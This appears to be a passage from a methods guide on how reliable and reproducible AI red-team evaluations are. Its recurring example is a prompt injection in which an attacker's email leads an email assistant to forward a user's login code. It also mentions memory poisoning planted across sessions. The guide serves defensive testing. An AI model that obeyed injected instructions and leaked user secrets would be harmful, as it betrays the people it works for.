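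Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to compare evidence that a system can produce a harmful output with evidence of how often it does. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. If a procedure for confirming harmful outputs gives a false alarm 1% of the time, a confirmed output favours "the system can do this" over "it can't" by a factor of about 100. The same evidence is much weaker about rates. One harmful output in 520 prompts favours a harm rate of 0.1% over a rate of 0.05% by a factor of only about 1.5.

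Harmless results are poor evidence that a system can't do something harmful, because a rare harm usually wouldn't appear in the trials anyway. But they can be good evidence that a fairly common harm is less common than somebody feared. For example, 520 harmless results in a row are about 14 times more probable at a harm rate of 0.5% than at 1%. Kaur's calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent.

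### One success in 200 runs

Suppose the email assistant had leaked the code in 1 run of 200. The existence claim would then depend on that one run, so the red team would have to rule out a mistake by the judge. A judge with a false alarm rate of 0.5% per run has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 runs (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). By Kaur's formula, a success that nobody had checked would favour the claim "it can happen" by a factor of only about 1.6.

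Reading the trajectory makes the evidence far stronger. The attacker's address appeared only in the attacker's message, so if the assistant sent the code there, the attack almost certainly caused it. The cause is less clear for other goals. An agent that deletes a file might have deleted it without any attack, and the red team would need control runs to check. Zhang and colleagues ran a control with an exploit that did nothing for each of 25 pairings of an app and a type of attacker, and none of these controls set off their detectors.

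A checked leak proves that the assistant can send the code to an attacker in this set-up, but the leak rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to nearly 3%. Even if the true rate is exactly 0.5%, another team that makes 200 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no leak, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A second batch of 200 runs with no leaks is therefore no reason to withdraw the finding.

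The report should also specify whether the 200 runs used the same message. If the red team tried 200 different messages once each, the successful one was run only once, and its own success rate might be 40% or more. It would then make sense to run that message another 20 times. If all 200 runs used the same message, another 20 would probably add nothing.

### A finding that vanishes after a silent update

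In another case, the red team records 8 leaks in 20 runs in March. In April the same message produces none in 20. If the leak rate were still 40%, the chance of seeing no leaks in 20 runs would be about 1 in 27,000 (0.6²⁰), so something has almost certainly changed. The provider may have updated the model without announcing it, but the scaffold, a filter or the inbox could also have changed.

Evaluators often don't have the records to tell these apart. Zhang and colleagues note that their logs don't show which model version ran behind each model name. The scaffold also changed during their study. With Opus 4.8, 9 of 30 runs succeeded in an older version of Claude Code, compared with 14 of 70 in a newer one. The groups of runs differed in other ways too, and the researchers don't claim that the new version caused the drop.

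The red team should first check that its test still works, for example that the login code is still in the inbox and the assistant still opens the attacker's message. If so, the April result is good evidence that this message no longer works, or works much less often, but it doesn't refute the March finding. If the provider has replaced the March model, the April runs test carry-over to a new set-up, and nobody outside the company can still test repetition. The March record still proves that customers were exposed at the time, which matters to anyone deciding whether to check old mail for leaks.

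Whether the assistant is now safe depends on rediscovery, that is, whether a new search would find the weakness again. The update may have fixed the underlying weakness or only made the model ignore one phrasing. The agents in *MobileCybench* kept returning to the same vulnerabilities with different exploits, so the red team would learn more from rerunning its whole search than from sending the old message another 100 times.

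### A recording that nobody can trigger again

The hardest case is a leak that was fully recorded but has not recurred. The red team has every model output and tool result from the run in which the assistant sent the code, but 200 new runs with the same message were all harmless. The record replays perfectly, but this shows only that the scaffold and tools would carry out those steps if the model produced the same outputs.

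A partial replay tests whether a failure recurs from a given point in the run. Luan and colleagues rebuilt each recorded failed run up to the step where it went wrong, then let the model and tools run live. The same failure recurred in 81% of these attempts, compared with 68% when they restarted the whole task. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when they rebuilt two or three steps, and about 26 points when they rebuilt nine or more. The live part could still differ from the original run. In one case, a Wikipedia request that had succeeded in the original run failed in the replay because of a rate limit.

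The red team could restore the assistant to the moment before it called the send tool and let the model continue from there 200 times. If the code leaks in 60 of these runs, the model often makes the harmful choice once it reaches that point, but it rarely gets there. The team should then look for what led it there, because an attacker may be able to cause it on purpose.

If none of the 200 continuations leaks, the choice may have been very unlikely, the model may have changed, or the restored state may be incomplete. Liu and Lu's hidden differences in stored data show that matching outputs can't rule out an incomplete state. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replayed 70 of 94 recorded coding-agent trajectories exactly and dropped the other 24 because continuing from a different state would measure a different history. The red team has only one trajectory and can't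 drop it, so it should report the mismatch instead.

The recording, if genuine, still proves that the leak happened once. A copy of the email in the attacker's test account or an entry in the mail server's log would be independent evidence of the leak. The 200 harmless runs suggest that the leak rate in the current set-up is below about 1.5%. The developer can act on the recording without waiting for another leak. It contains a call that sent a login code to an unknown address without asking the user, and a replay will confirm that the scaffold still allows this.

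## Why identical inputs give different runs

If the red team restores the email assistant to the moment before a leak and lets it continue 200 times, the model gets the same prompt every time, but some continuations may send the login code and others may not. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the serving software picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and remains when the tester turns random selection off.

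### Sampling, temperature and seeds

For each new token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between logits, so the software picks the most likely token more often. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

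Suppose the assistant's decision depended on a single token, which starts either a call to the send tool (40% likely at a temperature of 1) or a harmless summary (60%). The leak rate would be 31% at a temperature of 0.5, 12% at 0.2, and 0% at 0. If the send call were instead 60% likely at a temperature of 1, the leak rate would rise to 69%, 88% and 100% at those same lower temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely choice even more likely, and that choice may be the harmful one. A real leak depends on many tokens, so real rates won't change this neatly.

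The draws come from a random number generator, so the same seed gives the same series of draws. If the software calls the send tool whenever the draw is below 0.40, a seed that produces a draw of 0.25 will cause a leak in every rerun. However, the seed does not fix the probability of the send call. If that probability is 0.40 in one run and 0.38 in the next, a draw of 0.39 leads to a leak in the first and a harmless summary in the second.

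### Rounding and the order of addition

The probabilities can differ between runs because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the problem with three numbers:

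(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

In the first line, the two small numbers together are large enough to make the total round up. In the second, they are added separately, and each is too small to change the rounded total. A model adds up a vast number of products for every token, so such differences can arise at many points.

The order of addition rarely changes by chance. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a large sum among many cores, but the operations that a model needs to generate text almost never add the partial results in the order that the cores happen to finish, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025). He and the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. Many engineers had assumed that the cores' finishing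 order caused the changes.

They found that batching was the main cause. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each core can take a whole sum. With a small one, a kernel may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. The server would repeat its answer if it received the same set of requests again, but users can't control what other users send.

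Besides batching, software libraries can make identical inputs give different results. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that rerunning a model in the same process gave exactly matching results at only 30% of positions. The researchers traced the difference to one component of Nvidia's cuDNN library, and every position matched once they disabled that component.

The type of GPU can also change the output, because the software chooses different kernels for different GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with greedy decoding on three types of GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. On a single GPU type, changes in batching alone altered up to about 25% of the outputs.

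Cooper and colleagues also found differences that looked like a hardware effect but came from the prompt. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight sent the model different text under the same settings. This produced differences on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched. An agent's scaffold may add the date, the time or a folder name in the same way. The red team should save the exact text that reaches the model and compare it between runs before attributing a difference to the GPU.

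### Near-ties between tokens

Rounding usually changes a logit too little to affect the output, but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". Another run of the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have". Every later token in the two runs then depended on different preceding text.

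Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at a temperature of 0, to talk about Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged later, at other points where the top tokens were almost equally likely.

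Such near-ties are common enough to affect most long outputs. Cooper and colleagues found that at about 1% of positions, the most likely token was at most 10% more probable than the second most likely. Based on their figures, changing the GPU type flips very roughly 3 tokens in every 1,000. If each token flips independently with probability p, an output of L tokens contains at least one flip with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.003, that is 26% for 100 tokens and 95% for 1,000, and agents often generate thousands of tokens in a run.

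Runs that produce different text can still reach the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 maths word problems (2.5%). The effect can be much larger when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Its accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. Using 32-bit arithmetic eliminated this variation, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs.

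The same researchers also ran each of the 30 problems 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Every model's mean accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.9 points across different numbers of GPUs and batch sizes. A change of hardware can thus determine whether a particular run leaks while barely changing the leak rate. Many sampled runs protect a red team's estimate of that rate against rounding better than one run at a temperature of 0.

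### Batch-invariant inference

Batch-invariant inference removes batch effects by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The first versions of deterministic inference were slow. Generating 1,000 short replies with an 8-billion-parameter model took Thinking Machines Lab 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a model of the same size. In late 2026, Xin and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns on larger models spread over four GPUs. In deterministic mode, the serving program SGLang took 1.6 to 6.3 times its normal time per token, and vLLM, a competing program, took 2.8 to 10.3 times. A deterministic request can also slow down other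 users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server generated 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests but only about 415 once a single deterministic request joined them.

These slowdowns seem to come more from immature software than from determinism itself. Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels that already give consistent results and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead from batch-invariant kernels written for that model.

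In 2026, anyone who serves an open-weight model can use the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's mode is still in beta and supports recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, according to its *Batch Invariance* page, which lists the models the developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode. Both modes also work at temperatures above 0 if each request includes a seed.

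A tester still has to check that deterministic mode works for the model in question. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits while varying the batch, the way the server split up a long prompt, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. Reuse matters for agents because the scaffold resends the growing prompt at every step, and the server may or may not have kept its earlier results. On Llama 3.1 8B, the logits matched in all 784 comparisons under vLLM's deterministic mode. On Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list, the deterministic modes of both programs produced mismatches in every kind of test. A logit mismatch doesn't always change a token, but it means the guarantee has failed.

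### Sixty thousand coding runs

The best measurements of this variation in agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software that the agent must fix, with automated tests to check the fixes. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures (a recommended value and 0), and ran each of the 12 configurations through the benchmark ten times. This produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

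Published scores often come from a single run of a benchmark. In this study, the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For one scaffold, R2E-Gym, the table gives the mean share of problems solved and the range over ten runs.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% (21.4–26.4%) | 22.3% (19.8–25.2%) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% (31.6–37.0%) | 19.2% (17.0–21.6%) |
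| Devstral-2 | 34.9% (32.2–37.0%) | 35.4% (32.0–37.8%) |

Devstral-2 in the other scaffold had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%, at a temperature of 0. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation for any of the six model-scaffold pairs, and for some it rose. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so some of these increases may be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the serving software and the environment, but didn't measure the two separately.

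DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer problems at a temperature of 0. If a red team tests the assistant at 0 but customers use it at 1, the team is in effect testing a different agent, and the leak rate it measures could be higher or lower than the one customers face.

Scores over 500 problems also hide most of the variation in individual problems. DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. So on about 37% of the problems, some attempts succeeded and others failed, as happened in the 20 runs of the email assistant. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per problem, and more runs to detect smaller differences.

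They compared pairs of trajectories token by token to find out when runs separate. For DeepSWE-preview in their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Token 56 is only a few sentences into a run that may involve dozens of tool calls.

One of their examples shows how a small difference can grow. They asked Qwen3-32B, at a temperature of 0, to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, the model's reasoning turned to searching for the Paginator class in one run and to checking the Django source code in the other. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole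 directory, studied more of the code, found the right place and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a cascade from one token to opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't show how much token 94 mattered, because each run could have gone right or wrong at many later points. A better test would be to restart the agent many times from each version of that token. If most restarts from the first version failed and most from the second succeeded, the difference in outcomes could be attributed to the token.

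These were all tests of ability, with no attacker, so applying the results to attacks is an inference. Sampling and rounding work in the same way whatever the text is about, and the repeated attacks in *SkillSafetyBench* also changed outcome from run to run. Early splits could matter for the email assistant as well. Two runs may already differ in their reasoning, or in the order in which the assistant opens the messages, before the attacker's text enters the prompt. But summarising an inbox takes fewer steps than repairing software, which leaves less room for small differences to grow. An attack may also be so strong, or so weak, that nearly every path ends the same way. The 2.2 to 6.0 points are therefore a poor guide to the spread that a red team should expect in an attack success rate. (If a language model judges the runs, its verdicts can vary for the same reasons.)

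### What an outside tester can't fix

A red team that attacks a commercial assistant usually has no deterministic mode to turn on, only weaker controls. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the seed as a best-effort control that doesn't guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint", a code for its server configuration, which may change a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs should be mostly identical, though Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is still not uncommon. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the company's newer Responses interface has no seed setting.

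Temperature control may also be unavailable. According to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature settings and ignores any in a request. A red team could report "temperature 0" without knowing that the setting had no effect.

The provider can also update the model without announcing it, as it may have done between March and April in the earlier example. If the provider also runs the agent loop, its changes can affect the scaffold. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI changed a default in its hosted agent service so that compaction, which condenses a long conversation to save space, now runs in the background. A change like this might affect how much of the attacker's message is still in the prompt when the agent decides what to do. OpenAI announced this change, so a tester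 can note the date.

A provider may also route requests for one model to several types of GPU, or send some of them to a new version it is testing. Suppose half of the assistant's requests went to a version that leaks 80% of the time and half to a version that never leaks. The red team would see 8 leaks in 20 runs on average, a 40% rate that neither version has. If the provider then moved all its customers to one version, the rate would double or drop to zero.

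The provider may also add a hidden system prompt before the user's request. This prompt might include the date or differ between customers, so two apparently identical runs could start from different prompts. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. An outside tester may be unable to tell whether a filter removed a message or the model ignored it. The difference matters for a fix, because a model protected only by a filter is as easy to hijack as before if an attacker gets past the filter.

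The red team can't control any of this, but it can make changes easier to notice by recording the time of each run and any fingerprint, spreading the runs over several days, and sending a few fixed, harmless requests alongside the attack. If the answers to those requests change when the leak rate does, the provider has probably changed something general, such as the model. If only the leak rate changes, a new filter is more likely.

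### Would full determinism solve the problem?

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact reproducibility as a tractable engineering problem, and Detent's low overhead supports that view. One might conclude that red teams should insist on deterministic agents, so that the developer could run the attack once and trust the result.

If the model, prompt, seed and tool results were all fixed, a run that leaked data would leak it again every time it was repeated. A developer could then see the leak instead of closing the ticket after one harmless summary.

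A repeatable run doesn't show how often an attack would succeed across users' runs. A deterministic assistant gives the same output for the same input, but no two users have the same inbox. When two options are nearly tied, one extra newsletter in the prompt can change which one the assistant picks, just as a different seed can. Results would then vary with the inbox instead of with random draws, and the attack might still succeed against about 40% of users.

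A fixed seed can hide an attack's success rate. In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another. If a red team repeated the email attack 20 times in this mode without changing the seed, it would get the same run each time and report either 0 or 20 leaks. That count would be correct for seed 42 but badly wrong as an estimate of the attack's 40% leak rate.

Determinism is more useful across 20 runs that each use a different, recorded seed. The share of runs that leak estimates the leak rate for that inbox, and the developer can rerun any leak exactly. Exact reruns require a model that the developer or the red team hosts, and a mail tool that returns the same messages in the same order every time.

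## Environment state and isolation between runs

Environment state is everything outside the model that can change a run. For the email assistant, this includes files, mailboxes, accounts, memory it keeps between sessions, cached results, the clock, content it can reach over the network, rate limits, and other runs in progress at the same time. The agent can change some of this state as it works. For example, sending mail changes the mailbox, so the mail tool may return different messages later.

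### How one run changes the next

Suppose the assistant forwards the login code in run 1, and nobody resets the mailbox. In run 2, it sees in its recent mail that it has already sent a code to this address. It may then treat a second transfer as routine or decide that the job is done. The assistant may also have marked the attacker's message as read in run 1, so if it opens only unread mail, it won't see the attack in run 2. Leftover state can therefore raise or lower the leak rate, even if the success check ignores old messages.

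The effect can be large. Suppose the assistant leaks the code 20% of the time from a clean mailbox, but 50% of the time once the sent folder contains an earlier leak. The expected number of leaks in 20 consecutive runs is

20 × 0.5 − 0.3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁹) ≈ 8.5

The red team's 8 leaks in 20 runs would fit this pattern well, but the attack would succeed only 20% of the time against a user whose assistant had never leaked anything.

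Real evaluations have had similar leaks between runs. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) left by earlier attempts. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. The 400 runs shared two deployments of the server, and one attack tool kept a cache on the attacking machine that nobody cleared. Only the first run against each deployment started with an empty cache, so the other 398 reused earlier results. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and didn't change the number of steps. The effect on the results was probably small, but only because the cache held nothing that changed the models' decisions.

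### Giving every run the same start

The red team first needs a snapshot, a saved copy of the complete starting state. A script should fill the mailbox with the ordinary messages, the login code and the attacker's message, using the same senders, times and order each time. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. Setup scripts create the inbox contents and other user data, and a reset function returns a service to any saved snapshot.

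Each run should then start in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files that the test harness creates for the run and deletes afterwards. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) did this in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*. They tested 24 combinations of model, attacker's goal and form of injected text, with 50 runs of each, and created new containers for each of the 1,200 runs. The containers shared only an isolated internal network. In half of the runs, the attacker's goal was to make the agent alter code on an internal server. If that server had kept its state between runs, one successful attack would have left altered code in place for the next run.

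A fresh container doesn't reset anything stored outside it. Twenty containers that use the same model provider account share its rate limit, and a hosted assistant may keep its memory on the vendor's servers. The red team has to clear that memory separately or use a new account for each run.

The containers also need the same computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 results under six resource limits, with the same model and scaffold. When the system killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory or processing power, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. Tripling the recommended resources removed most crashes without a clear change in the success rate. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with heavier methods,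 such as installing large software packages, so the limit was changing what the test measured. A report should give both the resources each container is guaranteed and the limit at which the system kills it.

Folder and account names can affect how an agent behaves. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider agents would choose when the prompt named none. The test ran under the username "azureuser", and the agent chose Azure, Microsoft's own service. The testers couldn't tell whether the name had caused the choice. They also saw agents skip security features when a folder name contained a word like "test" or "demo". A mailbox called "injection-test" could similarly make an email assistant more suspicious, or more careless, than it would be with a customer's mail, a problem that neutral names avoid.

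Every run should start with the clock set to the same time. If the login code is valid for ten minutes, for example, every run could begin two minutes after the code arrives. The clock should then advance normally, because a code that never expires would make the attack easier than it is in practice. A false date can break secure connections to outside servers, so setting the clock works best on a closed network. If the agent must use live services, the setup script can instead calculate the dates in the messages from the real time at the start of each run.

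A closed network also keeps the agent from finding information about the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) reports that agents with web search found test questions together with their answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Such an agent might likewise find a published description of the red team's attack and recognise the attack from it. The red team can block all traffic except what the scenario needs, or record the network responses once and replay them in later runs.

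Some influences will remain, so the red team should randomise the order of its runs. If it compares two versions of the assistant, it should mix their runs instead of finishing one version first. Erdem tested the four models one after another over about 60 hours, and an overload at Anthropic occurred during Claude's seven hours. Claude exploited the server's database flaw in 84% of its first 50 runs but 54% of its last 50. If Erdem had spread Claude's runs over the whole 60 hours, the overload would probably have affected fewer of them. Anthropic's engineers have also noticed success rates changing with the time of day, though they haven't measured the effect.

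Finally, the test harness should check that every run starts from the same state. Before the first prompt, it can export the messages, read/unread markers, folders, stored memory, tool list and software versions, and compute a hash, a short string that changes if any of the data changes. If the hash doesn't match the snapshot's, the run shouldn't start. The export has to leave out details that legitimately differ between runs, such as a container's randomly generated name. The check also needs to be tested with a run that leaked the code, because a reset may restore the inbox but miss the sent folder.

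### Attacks that need more than one session

Some attacks depend on state that persists between sessions. An attacker might plant a false instruction in the assistant's memory on Monday and rely on it on Thursday. If the red team cleared the memory between sessions, the attack would fail every time, even if it worked well against real users. For such an attack, one run should cover the whole sequence of sessions, and the reset should come after the last one.

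The same applies to an attacker who sends a new message every night. Repeated runs from a clean mailbox estimate the chance that the first message works, but they can't show whether five ignored messages make the sixth more or less likely to succeed. To test that, the red team could run 20 six-night sequences, each from the same snapshot. This would give 20 independent results instead of 120, because earlier nights in a sequence can affect later ones.

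### Live websites and other people's servers

Nobody outside a company can restore its website to an earlier version. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such services change by repeating the tool calls from 246 recorded agent runs on the live servers. They used no model, so sampling could not cause any differences. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% gave identical results. Almost all the others worked but returned different results, and only 0.4% failed because a tool had changed or its data had disappeared.

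The rate of change depended heavily on the type of service. Tools for software developers returned identical results 90% of the time, compared with 19–25% for search-ranked scholarly and government sources. If changes were independent, a repeated five-call run would get all the same results as before 59% of the time at the 90% rate (0.9⁵) and about 0.1% of the time at the 25% rate. Many of the differences may be too small to affect an agent's decisions, but Kamiński and colleagues didn't test this. Still, a red team that repeats an attack through live search will rarely give the agent the same inputs.

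Saved results can also go out of date while agents perform as well as before. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, by checking their claims against live web pages. When they rescored the same saved outputs, the mean score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. They also ran three agents afresh 30 days apart, scoring each set promptly, and found no systematic decline, presumably because the agents adapted to the changed pages. A saved attack may also go out of date if it depends on a page that has since moved.

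Over longer periods, some tasks stop working entirely. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark based on real websites, expired within a year. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, which run on live sites such as Amazon and Google Flights, and found more than 75 with fixed dates, many of which had passed. Evaluators had handled such problems differently, so their published success rates came from different sets of tasks. One company dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult, while others dropped 8, 3 or an undisclosed number.

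Akkil and colleagues revised the benchmark and measured a 68.6% success rate for OpenAI's Operator agent, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Scores can differ this much when people use the same benchmark name for different tests. The gap doesn't measure how much the websites had changed, because the revision also replaced easy tasks and tightened the rules.

A site's content can also vary with the visitor's location. Akkil and colleagues note that the sports site ESPN can show or hide whole sports this way, and that sites in the European Union may add cookie banners. They recommend running every test from the same country. *TimeWarp* (2026) expects CAPTCHAs and other barriers to automated visitors to become more restrictive.

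Third-party accounts have a history that their owner can't erase. If the red team sends its message through a commercial mail service 20 times, the spam filter may learn to recognise it, and run 20 then faces a stronger defence than run 1. Deleting the messages won't reset the filter. A new account for each run might help, but providers often treat new accounts with more suspicion than old ones.

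When a test has to use a live service, harmless control runs can also help reveal service failures, because a broken website should disrupt them as well as the attack runs. The red team should also save what the service returned in each run. The KNOWS benchmark, which *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduced, has a useful long-term policy. Its maintainers have promised to check by hand the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend most on live pages, and to archive every earlier version so that old results remain interpretable.

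### When the provider cuts a run short

Some runs end before the agent has had a fair chance to succeed or fail. In Erdem's study, the Claude runs used Claude Sonnet 4, and a run succeeded if the model broke into all three services on the server. Anthropic's servers rejected 91 of 1,135 calls because they were overloaded. Erdem's scaffold didn't wait and retry after these errors, and they cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The other 61 all succeeded. Three of those 61 had also met an overload error but recovered from it. The success rate therefore depends on which runs count:

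| Rule | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run | 61 of 100 | 61% |
| Exclude runs that failed after an overload error | 61 of 61 | 100% |
| Exclude every run with an overload error | 58 of 58 | 100% |

The 61% describes how this scaffold performed during an outage, and it is a poor estimate of what the model can do when its provider is working. A true rate below about 95% would rarely produce 58 successes in a row.

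The choice of rule also changes which model ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 85 of its 100 runs, well ahead of Claude under the first rule but behind it under the other two. Erdem argues that the outage didn't bias Claude's estimated rates because its cause was unrelated to the model's behaviour. That would be right if the interrupted runs were excluded, but Erdem's comparisons between models keep all 100 runs in the denominator and so count the outage against Claude.

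An earlier draft of the paper contained a more serious mistake. It reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, because the scaffold gave overload errors the same label as refusals and 42 runs contained at least one overload error. All 91 entries in the logs had the same error message and came back in about half a second, whereas real replies took 2.2 to 5 seconds. In a red-team test, this mislabeling makes an outage look like safe behavior by the model. Erdem now recommends that logs record provider failures separately from the model's own decisions.

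### Exclusion rules

The second and third rules in the table give the same percentage, but only the third is sound in general. The second keeps a run with an error if it succeeded and drops it if it failed, which can only raise the rate. An exclusion rule should depend on an event in the log, such as an overload error or a crashed mail server, and should apply equally to leaks and harmless runs. Ideally, the person who applies it doesn't know how the run ended.

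If a run crashes just after the assistant sends the code to the attacker, it is better to leave that run out of the leak rate and report the leak separately, because it still proves that the assistant can send the code. Runs that crashed before a leak could happen should also be left out. Counting only the first kind would make the rate too high.

Discarding every run that hits an error can introduce bias, even though the rule ignores outcomes, because longer runs have more chances to fail. Suppose each call to the model has an 8% chance of failing, a harmless run takes four calls, and a leaking run takes six. About 72% of harmless runs would finish, compared with 61% of leaking runs. A true leak rate of 40% would appear as 36% among the completed runs. Retrying a failed call within the run, after a short wait, avoids most of this loss.

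Retrying whole runs needs more care. Huang and colleagues discard any attempt that ends in a timeout or execution failure and retry until one run completes. This gives every agent a full set of results, but an agent that often gets stuck receives extra chances. Akkil and colleagues use a clearer rule, allowing a retry only when the failure clearly has an external cause, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a website outage. Reasoning mistakes, navigation mistakes and bugs in the agent itself count as failures. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a website that the task requires.

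For the email assistant, the red team could decide before the first run that a run is invalid if the starting state doesn't match the snapshot, the model provider still returns an error after three retries, or the mail tool crashes. A run in which the assistant never opens the attacker's message would be valid, because ignoring that message is part of the assistant's behaviour. The test harness would replace each invalid run with a new one from the snapshot. If more than 2 of the first 20 runs were invalid, the team would stop and repair the set-up before starting again.

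The report should give the number of runs started, the number excluded for each reason, and the range of rates possible if the excluded runs were counted. Kamiński and colleagues did this for 320 tool calls whose failures they couldn't explain. They left these calls out of their main result, but calculated that even if all 320 were permanent breakages, at most 26% of calls would have broken. In the earlier example of a mail tool that crashed in 4 of the assistant's 20 runs, the report would give 50% as the main result and 40% to 60% as the range, because anywhere from none to all of the 4 crashed runs might otherwise have leaked.

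This calculation requires a record of every run, including those that failed immediately. Erdem's test harness deleted any run in which every step failed and retried it up to three times, so the 100 runs per model may leave out some that the outage stopped completely.

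## Live, simulated and recorded tools

A red team can reset a mailbox it runs, but not Gmail's spam filter or a bank's payment system. Live tools are also risky because a successful attack sends a real message or moves real money. Red teams therefore often keep the model live and replace the tools. The replacements determine what the agent reads after each tool call, so they alone can raise or lower the attack success rate.

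### Test doubles

Software testers call any stand-in for a real component a test double. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, compares it to the stunt double who replaces an actor in a dangerous scene. The double must accept the same calls as the real component but otherwise needs to resemble it only as closely as the test requires.

Meszaros distinguishes several types of test double. A stub returns prepared answers, and a spy is a stub that also records the calls it receives. A mock checks the calls it receives against a list of expected ones. A fake is a working but simpler version of the component, such as an in-memory database. Batchelder (2007), in *XUnit patterns*, quotes similar definitions from the software engineer Martin Fowler, who adds that stubs usually don't respond to calls the test didn't plan for.

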